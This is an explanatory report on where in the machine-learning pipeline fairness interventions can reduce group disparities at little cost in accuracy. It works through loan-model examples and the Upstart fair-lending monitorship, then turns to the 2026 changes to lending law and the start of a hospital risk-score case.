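# Where to intervene in the machine-learning pipeline to make models fairer at little cost in accuracy

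## The steps of a machine-learning pipeline and how fairness and accuracy are measured

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer program derives from records of past cases and applies to new ones. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and tax agencies to choose returns for audit. The decisions often differ between groups of people. A lending model may approve a smaller share of women than of men, or reject a larger share of the Black applicants who would have repaid than of the white applicants who would have. These differences are called disparities, and over the past decade a large research field has looked for ways to reduce them.

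Much of that field assumed that a fairer model must be less accurate. In the law-review article *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) reject this as a description of how models behave in practice. Who is right depends a good deal on the stage at which someone tries to change the model. A model's pipeline is the sequence of steps from defining the problem to using the model daily. Every step involves choices, and a step at which a different choice could reduce a disparity is an intervention point. Black, Koepke and colleagues picture the process as a tree, with a branch for each choice and the finished models as leaves. A developer who settles early on one set of inputs never sees the models that other inputs would have produced.

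### One loan model, step by step

When a bank considers using a model for personal loans, the decision to use one at all can affect both fairness and accuracy. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* cites a 2002 study of mortgage lending in which removing loan officers' discretion was associated with a nearly 30% rise in approval rates for minority and low-income applicants and with better predictions of default.

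Problem definition comes next. The bank wants creditworthy borrowers, but creditworthiness isn't recorded directly, so the bank needs a prediction target, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. It might pick a missed payment within six months, default over the life of the loan, or dollars lost. These targets can rank the same applicants differently.

Then the bank collects and labels data. Each record pairs what the bank knew about a past applicant (the features) with whether they repaid (the label). The bank knows the label only for people it lent to, so it must either train on those borrowers alone or look for evidence about the people it refused, such as how they repaid other lenders.

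Data preparation turns the records into numbers that a program can use. If an applicant left the income field blank, the developer can delete the record or fill in an estimate. If blanks are more common in one group, deletion reduces that group's share of the data. Developers also decide at this stage which features to keep. Leaving out a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination) does not necessarily prevent a program from using the same information. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many features that each correlate slightly with sex can together predict it well, and a program will use that information if it improves the program's predictions.

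The developer chooses a type of model, such as a weighted sum of features or a large collection of decision trees, and a "loss", a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. In training, the program adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible. The trained model usually outputs a score that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying.

Testing compares candidate models on data that was not used to train them. The developer has to choose which measures to compare them on, and whether to include disparity. The chosen model then needs a final check on held-out data, which was used neither to train the models nor to choose between them, because a model chosen partly by luck looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates the need for this check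 with a deliberately unworkable lending rule, which approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid and everybody in the new data. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data.

The decision threshold turns scores into decisions. *Classification* uses the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. The lender breaks even on an applicant with a six-in-seven chance of repaying, so its threshold is about 86%. The people who set a threshold must also choose whether to apply the same one to everybody, which is a legally sensitive decision.

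Deployment is the last step. The bank decides whether loan officers may override the model and how often to recheck it. Approval rates by group are available at once, while repayment can take years to show. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a comparison of eight data sets from different fields, makes monitoring for drift a stage of its own. (Drift is a change over time in the people or patterns that a model meets.)

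Researchers usually sort fairness methods under three labels, and the labels cover less of this sequence than they seem to. Pre-processing changes the training data before the model sees them, for instance by giving some records more weight; it belongs to data preparation. In-processing changes the training step. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives its two standard forms. In one, the program minimises the loss subject to a cap on unfairness. In the other, it minimises

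loss + λ × unfairness,

where a larger λ (lambda) buys more fairness with more loss. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its output, which often means, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes, a different threshold for each group. It needs no retraining, so it also works on a model that someone else built.

None of the labels fits the choice of a prediction target, the collection of data or what happens after launch, and research has concentrated on the steps the labels do cover. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) reviewed about 1,000 fairness papers, found about 300 that dealt with a particular part of the pipeline, and report that the work clusters heavily on the modelling step. They also gave a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline to 37 students in a graduate course, all of whom had studied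 machine learning before. In an exercise afterwards, the students still had trouble connecting a harm to a step that could plausibly have caused it. One group, for example, attributed lending disparities to the "biases of developers". The classroom exercise was small, but its results are consistent with what the researchers say they see among practitioners.

### Measures of accuracy and of fairness

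In the loan example a "positive" is an applicant who repays. (Much of the credit industry predicts default and calls *that* the positive, which swaps the meanings of the terms below and causes endless confusion.)

Accuracy is the share of applicants for whom the model's decision matches the outcome. It can be high even for a useless model. If 98% of applicants repay, a model that approves everyone is 98% accurate. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves.

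AUC (area under the curve) is calculated from the scores before anyone sets a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, moving the threshold changes accuracy and approval rates but not AUC.

The baseline model is the one in use, or the one a developer would build without regard to fairness. A fairer model's loss in accuracy is the baseline's performance minus the fairer model's, on the same measure and the same data.

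The adverse impact ratio (AIR) measures fairness by dividing the protected group's selection rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, by the comparison group's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and researchers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This threshold resembles a rule of thumb from American discrimination law, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses it outside lending as a research convention and does not claim that a model above 0.8 is lawful.

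Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal across groups. Because it doesn't consider who would repay a loan, a bank could satisfy it by approving men and women at the same rate but choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women. The women it approved would then default more often. Equalized odds addresses this problem by requiring equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

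A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay. If two groups have different base rates and a model satisfies equalized odds, meaning that both groups have the same true and false positive rates, then the group with the higher base rate must have the higher selection rate, unless the model is worthless because it approves repayers and defaulters equally often. Approved applicants in that group will also repay more often, unless the model never approves a defaulter, so the model also fails a third common requirement, that approved applicants be equally likely to repay in every group.

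### Two worked examples

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. Model 1 approves 60 men, including all 50 who would repay, and 40 women, all of whom would repay. It wrongly approves 10 men and wrongly refuses 10 women. Model 2 approves 50 men and 50 women, with five wrong approvals and five wrong refusals in each group. Each model makes 20 errors in 200 decisions.

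If instead 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people. To equalise approvals at 50 men and 50 women, a model has to refuse at least ten men who would repay and approve at least ten women who would not.

| | Approved: men, women | Accuracy | AIR | True positive rate: men, women | False positive rate: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, Model 1 | 60, 40 | 90% | 0.67 | 100%, 80% | 20%, 0% |
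| Equal base rates, Model 2 | 50, 50 | 90% | 1 | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% |
| Unequal base rates, perfect model | 60, 40 | 100% | 0.67 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Unequal base rates, equal approvals | 50, 50 | 90% | 1 | 83%, 100% | 0%, 17% |

When base rates are equal, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 achieves both demographic parity and equalized odds with no loss of accuracy. When base rates are unequal, the perfect model has the same AIR as the lopsided Model 1. Of the two fairness criteria, the perfect model then satisfies only equalized odds, and the equal-approval model satisfies only demographic parity.

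No model that approves men and women at equal rates can make fewer than 20 errors here. If it approves *k* people in each group of 100, it makes at least |*k* − 60| errors among the men and at least |*k* − 40| among the women, and these sum to at least 20 for any *k*. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove more generally that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the gap between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the gap or more. If one group is a small minority, a model can have high overall accuracy even when nearly all its errors fall on that group.

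Equal approval rates do trade off against accuracy, but only above a certain level of accuracy. The equal-approval model in the table is 90% accurate. A bank whose present model is 85% accurate on these applicants can't use the theorem to justify unequal approval rates, since decisions exist that are both more accurate and perfectly equal. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any population, there is a level of performance below which some set of decisions with zero disparity does at least as well as the baseline, and above which removing the disparity reduces performance. In the example, a bank at 95% accuracy is above that level. With ten errors allowed, it can narrow the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to ten, but no further. Laufer and colleagues think that few real models are accurate enough for this limit to apply.

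They acknowledge that their proof shows only that such decisions exist for someone who already knows who will repay. A bank doesn't know this, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that makes those decisions.

*Classification* recounts an analysis by Hardt, Price and Srebro of 174,047 American credit records from 2003, using the assumption above that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. A single threshold for everybody made the most profit, followed by equalized odds and then demographic parity. Because the published data held only summary statistics, the analysts could only adjust thresholds, and the chapter warns that this may make the approach too pessimistic about profit. The results therefore measure the trade-off between fairness and profit only at the last step before deployment.

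### Why a change can cost little

Model 1 and Model 2 show the first way to make a model fairer with little loss of accuracy, which is to move errors between groups without adding to their number. This is possible because of model multiplicity, meaning that many models can have about equal accuracy but decide differently about individuals and groups. Black, Koepke and colleagues explain it with ten people and a model that gets one of them wrong. There are ten such models, one for each person who could be misjudged, and all are 90% accurate. With thousands of applicants there are vastly more combinations, and experiments that retrain one model many times do find models with about equal accuracy that decide differently. How close counts as "about equal" depends on the use, and in particular on whether the organisation would notice the difference in operation. Multiplicity is relevant to American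 discrimination law because the law recognises the idea of a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity.

If a model makes few errors, redistributing them will leave most of a large disparity in place.

Removing errors can also make a model fairer. Suppose the bank gets better information about the women in the first example and uses it to identify the ten repayers whom Model 1 refused. The bank then approves 60 men and 50 women, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and AIR rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

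Property tax assessment, a field far from lending, provides evidence that this happens. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used data on 26 million home sales, covering 95% of US counties. Assessors often work from sparse data, and their estimates drift towards the local average, so they value cheap houses too high and expensive houses too low. Owners of cheap houses therefore pay too large a share of the tax. When Smith and colleagues added more property features to simulated assessment models, accuracy improved in most cases, and gains in accuracy and in fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Their main fairness measure is how evenly the tax falls across house values, not the disparity between protected groups, but they also estimate that adding census data would reduce unfairness between neighbourhoods that differ in race and income.

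That paper explains why accuracy and fairness can rise together using the Pareto frontier, the set of models that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on the other. Current assessments are well inside the frontier, so they can improve on both. Whether fairness improves still depends on which errors are removed, and better data about the group that already does well can widen a gap. For example, if the bank had started from Model 2 and then found the five men it wrongly refused, accuracy would have risen to 92.5%, but AIR would have fallen from 1 to 0.91.

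The last way a change can make a model fairer with little real loss of accuracy is when the apparent loss comes from measuring accuracy against the wrong label. In the earlier example of applicants with unequal base rates, suppose the bank's label is "no missed payment in the first six months", and 60 men and 40 women are good borrowers by that label. Suppose also that ten of the other women missed one early payment and then repaid in full. A model that approves only the 60 men and 40 women is perfect by the label. A model that also approves those ten women has an AIR of 0.83 but is five points less accurate by the label. However, the bank wanted to predict repayment, and by that measure the second model is perfect and the first makes ten errors.

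A bad target also makes the fairness measures unreliable. Equalized odds compares decisions with recorded outcomes, so if the records are unfair to one group, a model can satisfy the criterion and still reproduce that unfairness. *Classification* suggests that where people can't agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend the use of machine learning.

### The best possible model

The natural yardstick for how much a model can improve is the Bayes-optimal model, the most accurate one that anyone could build from a given set of features. With an unlimited supply of past applicants, the bank could look up what fraction repaid for every combination of features, and approve new applicants when that fraction is above one half. This threshold assumes that wrongly approving an applicant is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. Even this rule makes mistakes. If 80% of applicants with a certain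 profile repay, approving them all is wrong for one in five, and no model with the same features can do better, because those features don't distinguish the applicants who will repay from those who will default. The Bayes error is the average rate of these unavoidable mistakes. It equals the average of min(*C*, 1 − *C*), where *C* is an applicant's true chance of repaying given the features.

At this limit, fairness costs accuracy. A single threshold on the true probabilities is the most accurate rule, and, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out, it generally violates the group fairness criteria. The most accurate rule that *does* satisfy demographic parity uses the same probabilities with a different threshold for each group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the formula:

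threshold = 1/2 ± λ / (2 × the group's share of applicants),

with a plus for the group that has the higher selection rate and a minus for the other. If the groups are equal in size and λ is 0.05, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45. If the disadvantaged group makes up only a fifth of applicants, its threshold drops to 0.375 while the other rises to about 0.53, because each extra approval moves a small group's selection rate further.

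Even here, the first steps barely reduce accuracy. Approving an applicant with a 49% chance of repaying, whom the rule would refuse, raises the chance of error from 49% to 51%, which adds 0.02 expected errors. Accuracy falls substantially only in the later steps, which reach applicants further from the cutoff.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) describes methods of all three kinds that aim at this same optimal rule. With unlimited data, it would therefore hardly matter whether a developer changed the training data, the training objective or the thresholds.

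The bank's data are finite, and with a few dozen features, most combinations never occur in its records, so the program has to estimate the fractions from roughly similar applicants. Real models therefore fall short of the limit, and many different models can fall short by the same amount. Black, Koepke and colleagues expect this multiplicity because only infinite data would single out one optimal model. They cite an audit of hiring software as evidence that models in areas covered by discrimination law can be very far from optimal. Sharma and colleagues also found room for improvement on a standard census data set for predicting income, where their estimate of the lowest achievable error under fairness constraints was below the error of the competing fairness methods.

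However, *Classification* reports the conventional wisdom that some common methods, such as gradient-boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), are often close to Bayes-optimal on tables with many more rows than columns. A large lender has such a table. If its model is already near the limit, retraining it in the hope of getting a better model by chance won't gain much, and adjusting the thresholds is close to the best that can be done with those scores.

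Both the scores and the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any model can achieve, depend on the chosen features and target. For example, some people who repay their loans may have the same income and credit history as some who default. If a record of rent payments helped tell them apart, the best possible model with that record added would make fewer errors than the best possible model using only income and credit history.

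## The Upstart lending model: a search limited to features and tuning

Upstart is an American company whose software decides for banks and other lenders who can have a personal loan and at what interest rate. It opened its platform in 2014, saying it wanted to approve more people with short credit histories. Its model uses information about applicants' education as well as the usual credit-file data. From 2020 to 2024, Upstart let an outside team test the model for discrimination and publish much of what they found. Hardly any lender has done this, so the findings are a rare public record of a search for a fairer version of a model in commercial use. The team varied only the model's input features and tuning settings.

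*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of Relman Colfax, the law firm that led the testing, traces the monitorship to an investigation published in February 2020 by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group. "Educational Redlining" concluded that applicants who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants because of their choice of school. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders, and Upstart began talks with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation. On 1 December 2020 the three agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). Relman Colfax brought in machine-learning and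 statistics consultants, and in its reports it calls the whole team the Monitor.

Before testing began, Upstart changed its model to group schools by their graduates' incomes instead of by average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had, on average, the same graduate income as all other schools. These changes to data preparation may have mattered a good deal, but their effect is unknown because the Monitor tested only the model that already included them.

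### The approval gap

American lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a close proxy. A close proxy is a variable that helps the model only or mainly because it correlates with the attribute. Disparate impact means disadvantaging a protected group through a neutral-looking practice without sufficient reason, even unintentionally.

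The test for disparate impact has three steps. The first is whether the practice materially disadvantages a protected group. If it does, the lender must show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The last step is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, in which case the lender may not keep using the original practice. In court, the plaintiff normally has to prove the first and last steps.

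Relman Colfax's second report as Monitor, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), describes how the team measured disparities. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know an applicant's race, so the team estimated it from surname and address. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% of being white counted half toward each group. The team deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness, because adjusting for an ordinary credit criterion would hide a disparity it causes, even if the criterion has a less discriminatory substitute.

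The Monitor treated an approval disparity as practically significant, meaning large enough to justify looking for alternatives, if the AIR was below 0.90. It chose a stricter threshold than the 0.8 rule of thumb from employment law, reasoning that a developer can alter a fully automated model and measure the effect far more easily than an employer can alter a hiring test. For interest rates, the Monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of all rates and set the threshold at 0.30.

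In early 2021, both Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90. The same was true a year later, when Hispanic applicants also had a disadvantage, though a smaller one. The Monitor found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants paid somewhat higher rates, but that none of these gaps reached its threshold of 0.30. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes Upstart's head of government affairs making a stronger claim, that the Monitor had confirmed the model "does not lead to pricing disparities".

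Approval also depends on price. Upstart's model predicts each applicant's risk of default and of early repayment, a second program turns those predictions into an interest rate, and the platform refuses the applicant if the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. Given the same predictions, a lender with a low maximum will therefore tend to have a larger gap in approvals and a smaller gap in prices than a lender with a high maximum. The Monitor's figures come from a lending partner with the highest maximum.

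The Monitor also checked for proxies and found no single variable likely to be acting as one for race, national origin, sex or age. It could not check the combinations of variables that a machine-learning model forms internally.

### How the search worked

The Monitor first built a copy of the part of Upstart's software that predicts default and early repayment. An optimisation program then searched for subsets of the existing features that would reduce the disparity while roughly preserving performance. For each subset, the team tuned the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how complex the model may become), retrained the model, and calculated its prediction error and disparities. The team then retrained the promising candidates inside Upstart's systems and ran their predictions through the pricing and approval stages to see who would get a loan.

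The program could not try every subset of features, because thirty features have more than a billion subsets and each would need its own tuning and training. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) write in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of their law-review article, that the Monitor searched every possible subset, but the Monitor itself describes a much more limited "tailored search". The search may well have missed a better subset.

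Besides performing adequately, an alternative had to pass the usual checks a lender makes on any new model. It could not push another protected group's AIR below 0.90, significantly worsen a disparity that was already that large, or predict risk meaningfully less accurately for some other group. If several models qualified, the Monitor might choose the one that most reduced the total number of approvals the affected groups were missing.

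The 0.90 threshold made it easier for alternative models to qualify. The Monitor gives the hypothetical example of a model that raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any deterioration for any group would exclude this model, but it could pass under the Monitor's rule because the AIR for women would still be well above 0.90.

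### What the Monitor found

Most candidates failed because they were too inaccurate or did not improve the AIR. The Monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), concentrates on two candidates, which it calls Model 2 and Model 4. It compares them with the baseline on Upstart's confidential "Error Metric", which combines errors in predicting default with errors in predicting early repayment, so lower values are better.

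| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher; figure withheld | Higher, to at least 0.90; figure withheld |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The Monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the baseline model before the analysis was finished. The team instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to its later models. The team also never checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups, which was one of its own conditions.

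The public version does not report how far Model 2 narrowed the gap, which is the most important number for fairness. It omits the original and new AIRs and the features that Model 2 dropped. It also omits the definition of the Error Metric and the baseline's score, so readers cannot convert 4.8 points into a percentage. The Monitor presents reaching 0.90 for every group as an advantage of Model 4 over Model 2, which suggests that Model 2 did not reach it. The most detailed public account of such a search therefore shows that the disparity shrank by a statistically significant amount with a small measured loss of accuracy, but not whether the reduction was large.

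The profit figures also need care, because the Monitor calculated them by assuming that the baseline model's predictions were exactly right. Under that assumption any other model must look worse, since each disagreement with the baseline counts as a mistake. The assumption was also false, as all three models predicted too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The calculation leaves out any good borrowers among the applicants Upstart had refused.

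Two other tests suggest that the loss of accuracy was small. When the team looked only at default, not early repayment, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did at every level of risk. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who repaid.

In the other test, the team checked whether a measured loss of accuracy persists over time. They trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first three months of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline in two of five subsets of the data. This is encouraging, but the team had used data up to 2021 to decide which features to drop, so information from the test period had leaked into the alternative. They also used a simpler model than Upstart's real one.

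### The dispute over equal performance

Upstart adopted nearly all of the Monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the Monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative performs as well as the baseline. The parties never resolved the disagreement.

Both sides started from cross-validation. Upstart divides its past loans at random into equal parts called folds, say five. It trains the model on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. The model's score is the average of the five errors. A different random split would give a slightly different score.

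The Monitor calculated how much the baseline's average would vary, and found a standard error of ten points. This means that with new folds the average would land within ten points of the original about 68% of the time. The Monitor called this range the Uncertainty Interval, and treated an alternative as equal if its own average fell inside it. Model 2 did and Model 4 did not. (A 95% interval would have been twice as wide and would have admitted Model 4, but the Monitor thought the narrower one easier to defend.)

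Upstart instead trains both models on identical folds, calculates at least 15 differences in error, and tests whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

A made-up example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose the baseline's errors on five folds are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is exactly five points higher on every fold. The baseline averages 500 with a standard error of about seven, so the alternative's average of 505 is inside the interval, and the models count as equal under the Monitor's method. Upstart's method uses a paired comparison, which cancels out differences in difficulty between folds, so under that method the alternative is reliably worse.

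Upstart's comparison is the statistically better way to find out which model is more accurate, but the Monitor wanted to know whether the difference is big enough to matter to the business. It argued that Upstart had put the baseline into use knowing that its error might turn out ten points higher than measured, so Upstart could not easily claim that a model 4.8 points worse would fail to meet its needs. The Monitor compared this to treating test scores within a narrow band as identical, a practice courts have accepted in employment cases. It also pointed out that some lenders tolerate a 5% deterioration in an accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and use the same tolerance when they consider fairer alternatives.

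Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on lenders and investors who buy loans based on its predictions and are very sensitive to accuracy. Its policy head, Nat Hoopes, told American Banker that regulators had not indicated that they were comfortable with sacrificing the prediction of credit risk, and he recalled the subprime mortgage crisis.

Neither rule is quite satisfactory. The width of the Monitor's interval depends on how precisely the baseline is measured, which is unrelated to how much error investors can tolerate. The Monitor calculated that using 15 folds instead of five would shrink the interval to about five points, though it cautioned that this was probably too narrow because the folds overlap. Model 2 would still have narrowly qualified. A lender with sparse, noisy data would have a wider interval and so more freedom to call models equal.

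Upstart's rule has the opposite problem, because with enough data a paired test can detect a difference too small for anyone to care about. Upstart doesn't apply this standard to its own updates. It typically wants an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model, so it evidently regards some real differences as unimportant. The parties needed to agree on how many points would matter to investors, but no such number appears in the public reports.

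The choice of rule strongly affects whether a lender adopts a fairer model. A developer tunes the baseline to do well on one measure, so a fairer alternative will often do slightly worse on that measure. Relman Colfax says a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common in its experience, although research questions whether it is inevitable. If a lender requires an alternative to perform as well as the baseline, it may search diligently and almost never adopt one, and the testing becomes what the Monitor calls "window-dressing".

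Upstart said it had found a better search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training. Upstart claimed this could reduce disparities substantially under its stricter accuracy rule, but the Monitor did not validate the details. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use the method in its searches only when the AIR fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The Monitor recommended adversarial debiasing in both ranges.

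### Why only two kinds of change?

In their 2023 survey, Black, Naidu and colleagues criticise the Monitor for searching at only one step of the pipeline. They call this approach almost certainly expensive and inefficient, and note that it took so long that Upstart changed its model before the search was finished. They suggest that the team might have found an acceptable model sooner with tools to locate the source of the disparity anywhere in the pipeline.

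That is plausible, but nobody has tried it on Upstart's data. The narrow search was also not the only cause of delay, since Relman Colfax reports that the safeguards protecting Upstart's confidential information made testing much slower than it would have been internally. Black, Koepke and colleagues count the case as a success for limited searching because the Monitor found viable alternatives after exploring only features and hyperparameters.

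The Monitor avoided other methods for legal reasons. In a passage that Black, Naidu and colleagues quote, it warned that some techniques from the fairness literature, such as using different models for different groups, "could raise independent fair lending risks". It preferred a method similar to the one lenders had used for years with simpler models, which was to add, drop or swap variables and check the effect.

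The legal risk depends on how a developer uses the protected attribute. Suppose a bank compares two models on past applicants, finds that they are about equally accurate, and chooses the one with the smaller racial gap. The model doesn't take a new applicant's race as an input, so her score would be the same if her race were different. The bank used race only to choose between the models. If the bank instead uses one model but sets a lower approval threshold for Black applicants, two people with identical scores can get different decisions because of race, which is disparate treatment.

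Training methods that penalise disparities are harder to classify because they use group labels during training, but the finished model doesn't need them. Black, Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The legal status of adversarial debiasing is also uncertain, since its second model needs group labels to detect a disparity.

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that merely comparing models by their racial effects did not become unlawful after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court decision that struck down race-conscious college admissions, though some people think it did. They say the Court objected to letting race tip decisions about individual applicants, and that the constitutional clause it applied does not directly bind private companies. This is their interpretation of the case, which did not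 involve lending models.

If they are right, the Monitor has a good legal reason to avoid group-specific thresholds and a fair one to avoid training penalties, but no legal reason to leave the rest of the pipeline alone. A developer can change the prediction target, collect more data or fill in missing values differently, and then use race only to compare the resulting models, as the Monitor did with its subsets of features.

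### The argument for a legal duty to search

The Upstart case depended on a company volunteering its data. Plaintiffs who have to prove that a better alternative exists usually have neither the data nor the money to train one. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore propose moving part of the burden to the second step of the disparate impact test, where a company would have to show that it had reasonably searched for less discriminatory alternatives before using its model.

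They base their argument on the word "necessary". Because of model multiplicity, a model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate alternative with a smaller one. A company can hardly call its model necessary, they argue, if a reasonable search would have found such an alternative. The company can also search at the lowest cost, since its developers already train and compare many candidates, and calculating one more measure for each takes little extra work. The duty would require the company to estimate applicants' demographics, test for disparities, search for alternatives, decide when to adopt them, and record why it stopped looking.

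The proposal has some precedent. In the early 1970s several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the complaining party's task, and this became the usual arrangement. But federal guidelines of 1978 still expected employers to look for alternatives when validating a hiring test, and some later courts have treated alternatives as part of the employer's case. The federal housing department, however, put the burden on plaintiffs in 2013, reasoning that a defendant would otherwise have to prove a negative. Requiring a reasonable search partly resolves that problem, because a company can document what it tried. In their longer article, Black and colleagues say that no court has yet addressed the question.

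The Upstart case is awkward evidence for the proposal, though. Black, Koepke and colleagues define an alternative conservatively, as a model with equal accuracy, and treat the Monitor's interval as one way of defining "equal", but Upstart rejected that definition. Black, Koepke and colleagues think a company under a duty to search would probably have found an alternative faster and more cheaply. They may be right, but Upstart was already searching and said that it favoured adopting less discriminatory models. A duty to search would not have ended the impasse unless a court or regulator also decided how much accuracy a lender must be willing to give up.

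Existing law sets no figure. Some courts have required alternatives to be "equally effective", others only "viable", and the housing department explicitly declined to adopt "equally effective". Some authorities accept that an alternative may cost something. For example, in settlements with the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the federal consumer-finance regulator listed alternative pricing policies that would have meant giving up interest revenue.

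### The change to lending law in 2026

The Monitor based its standard partly on the official commentary to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Under that commentary, a practice could be illegal if the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has since abandoned the disparate impact doctrine for credit. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the rule replaces the old language and commentary with a statement that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking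 for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

The old language dated from 1977. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) connects the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

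The 2026 rule also adds conditions and limits to special purpose credit programmes, a type of lending scheme that ECOA permits for disadvantaged groups, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Upstart had offered during the talks to set up such a programme, with lower rates targeted by neighbourhood, but the Monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it or endorse it.

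On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rollback of fair lending protections in federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Their lawyers are from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which was a party to the Upstart agreement. According to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, this is the second such suit.

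The Bureau changed its regulation, not the Act, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new interpretation. The rule also doesn't change the statutes on housing and employment. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991, so a mortgage lender or an employer can still face a private claim that it ignored a less discriminatory model. For personal loans like those Upstart arranges, the federal claim depends mainly on how courts read ECOA. The ban on disparate treatment remains however courts read it, so a lender that wants to reduce a disparity must avoid using race to decide who gets a loan.

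## A hospital risk score: predicting illness instead of cost

The Monitor's search did not change Upstart's prediction targets. The best-known evidence on the effect of changing the target comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial risk score that health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals want to offer it to the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million Americans a year.

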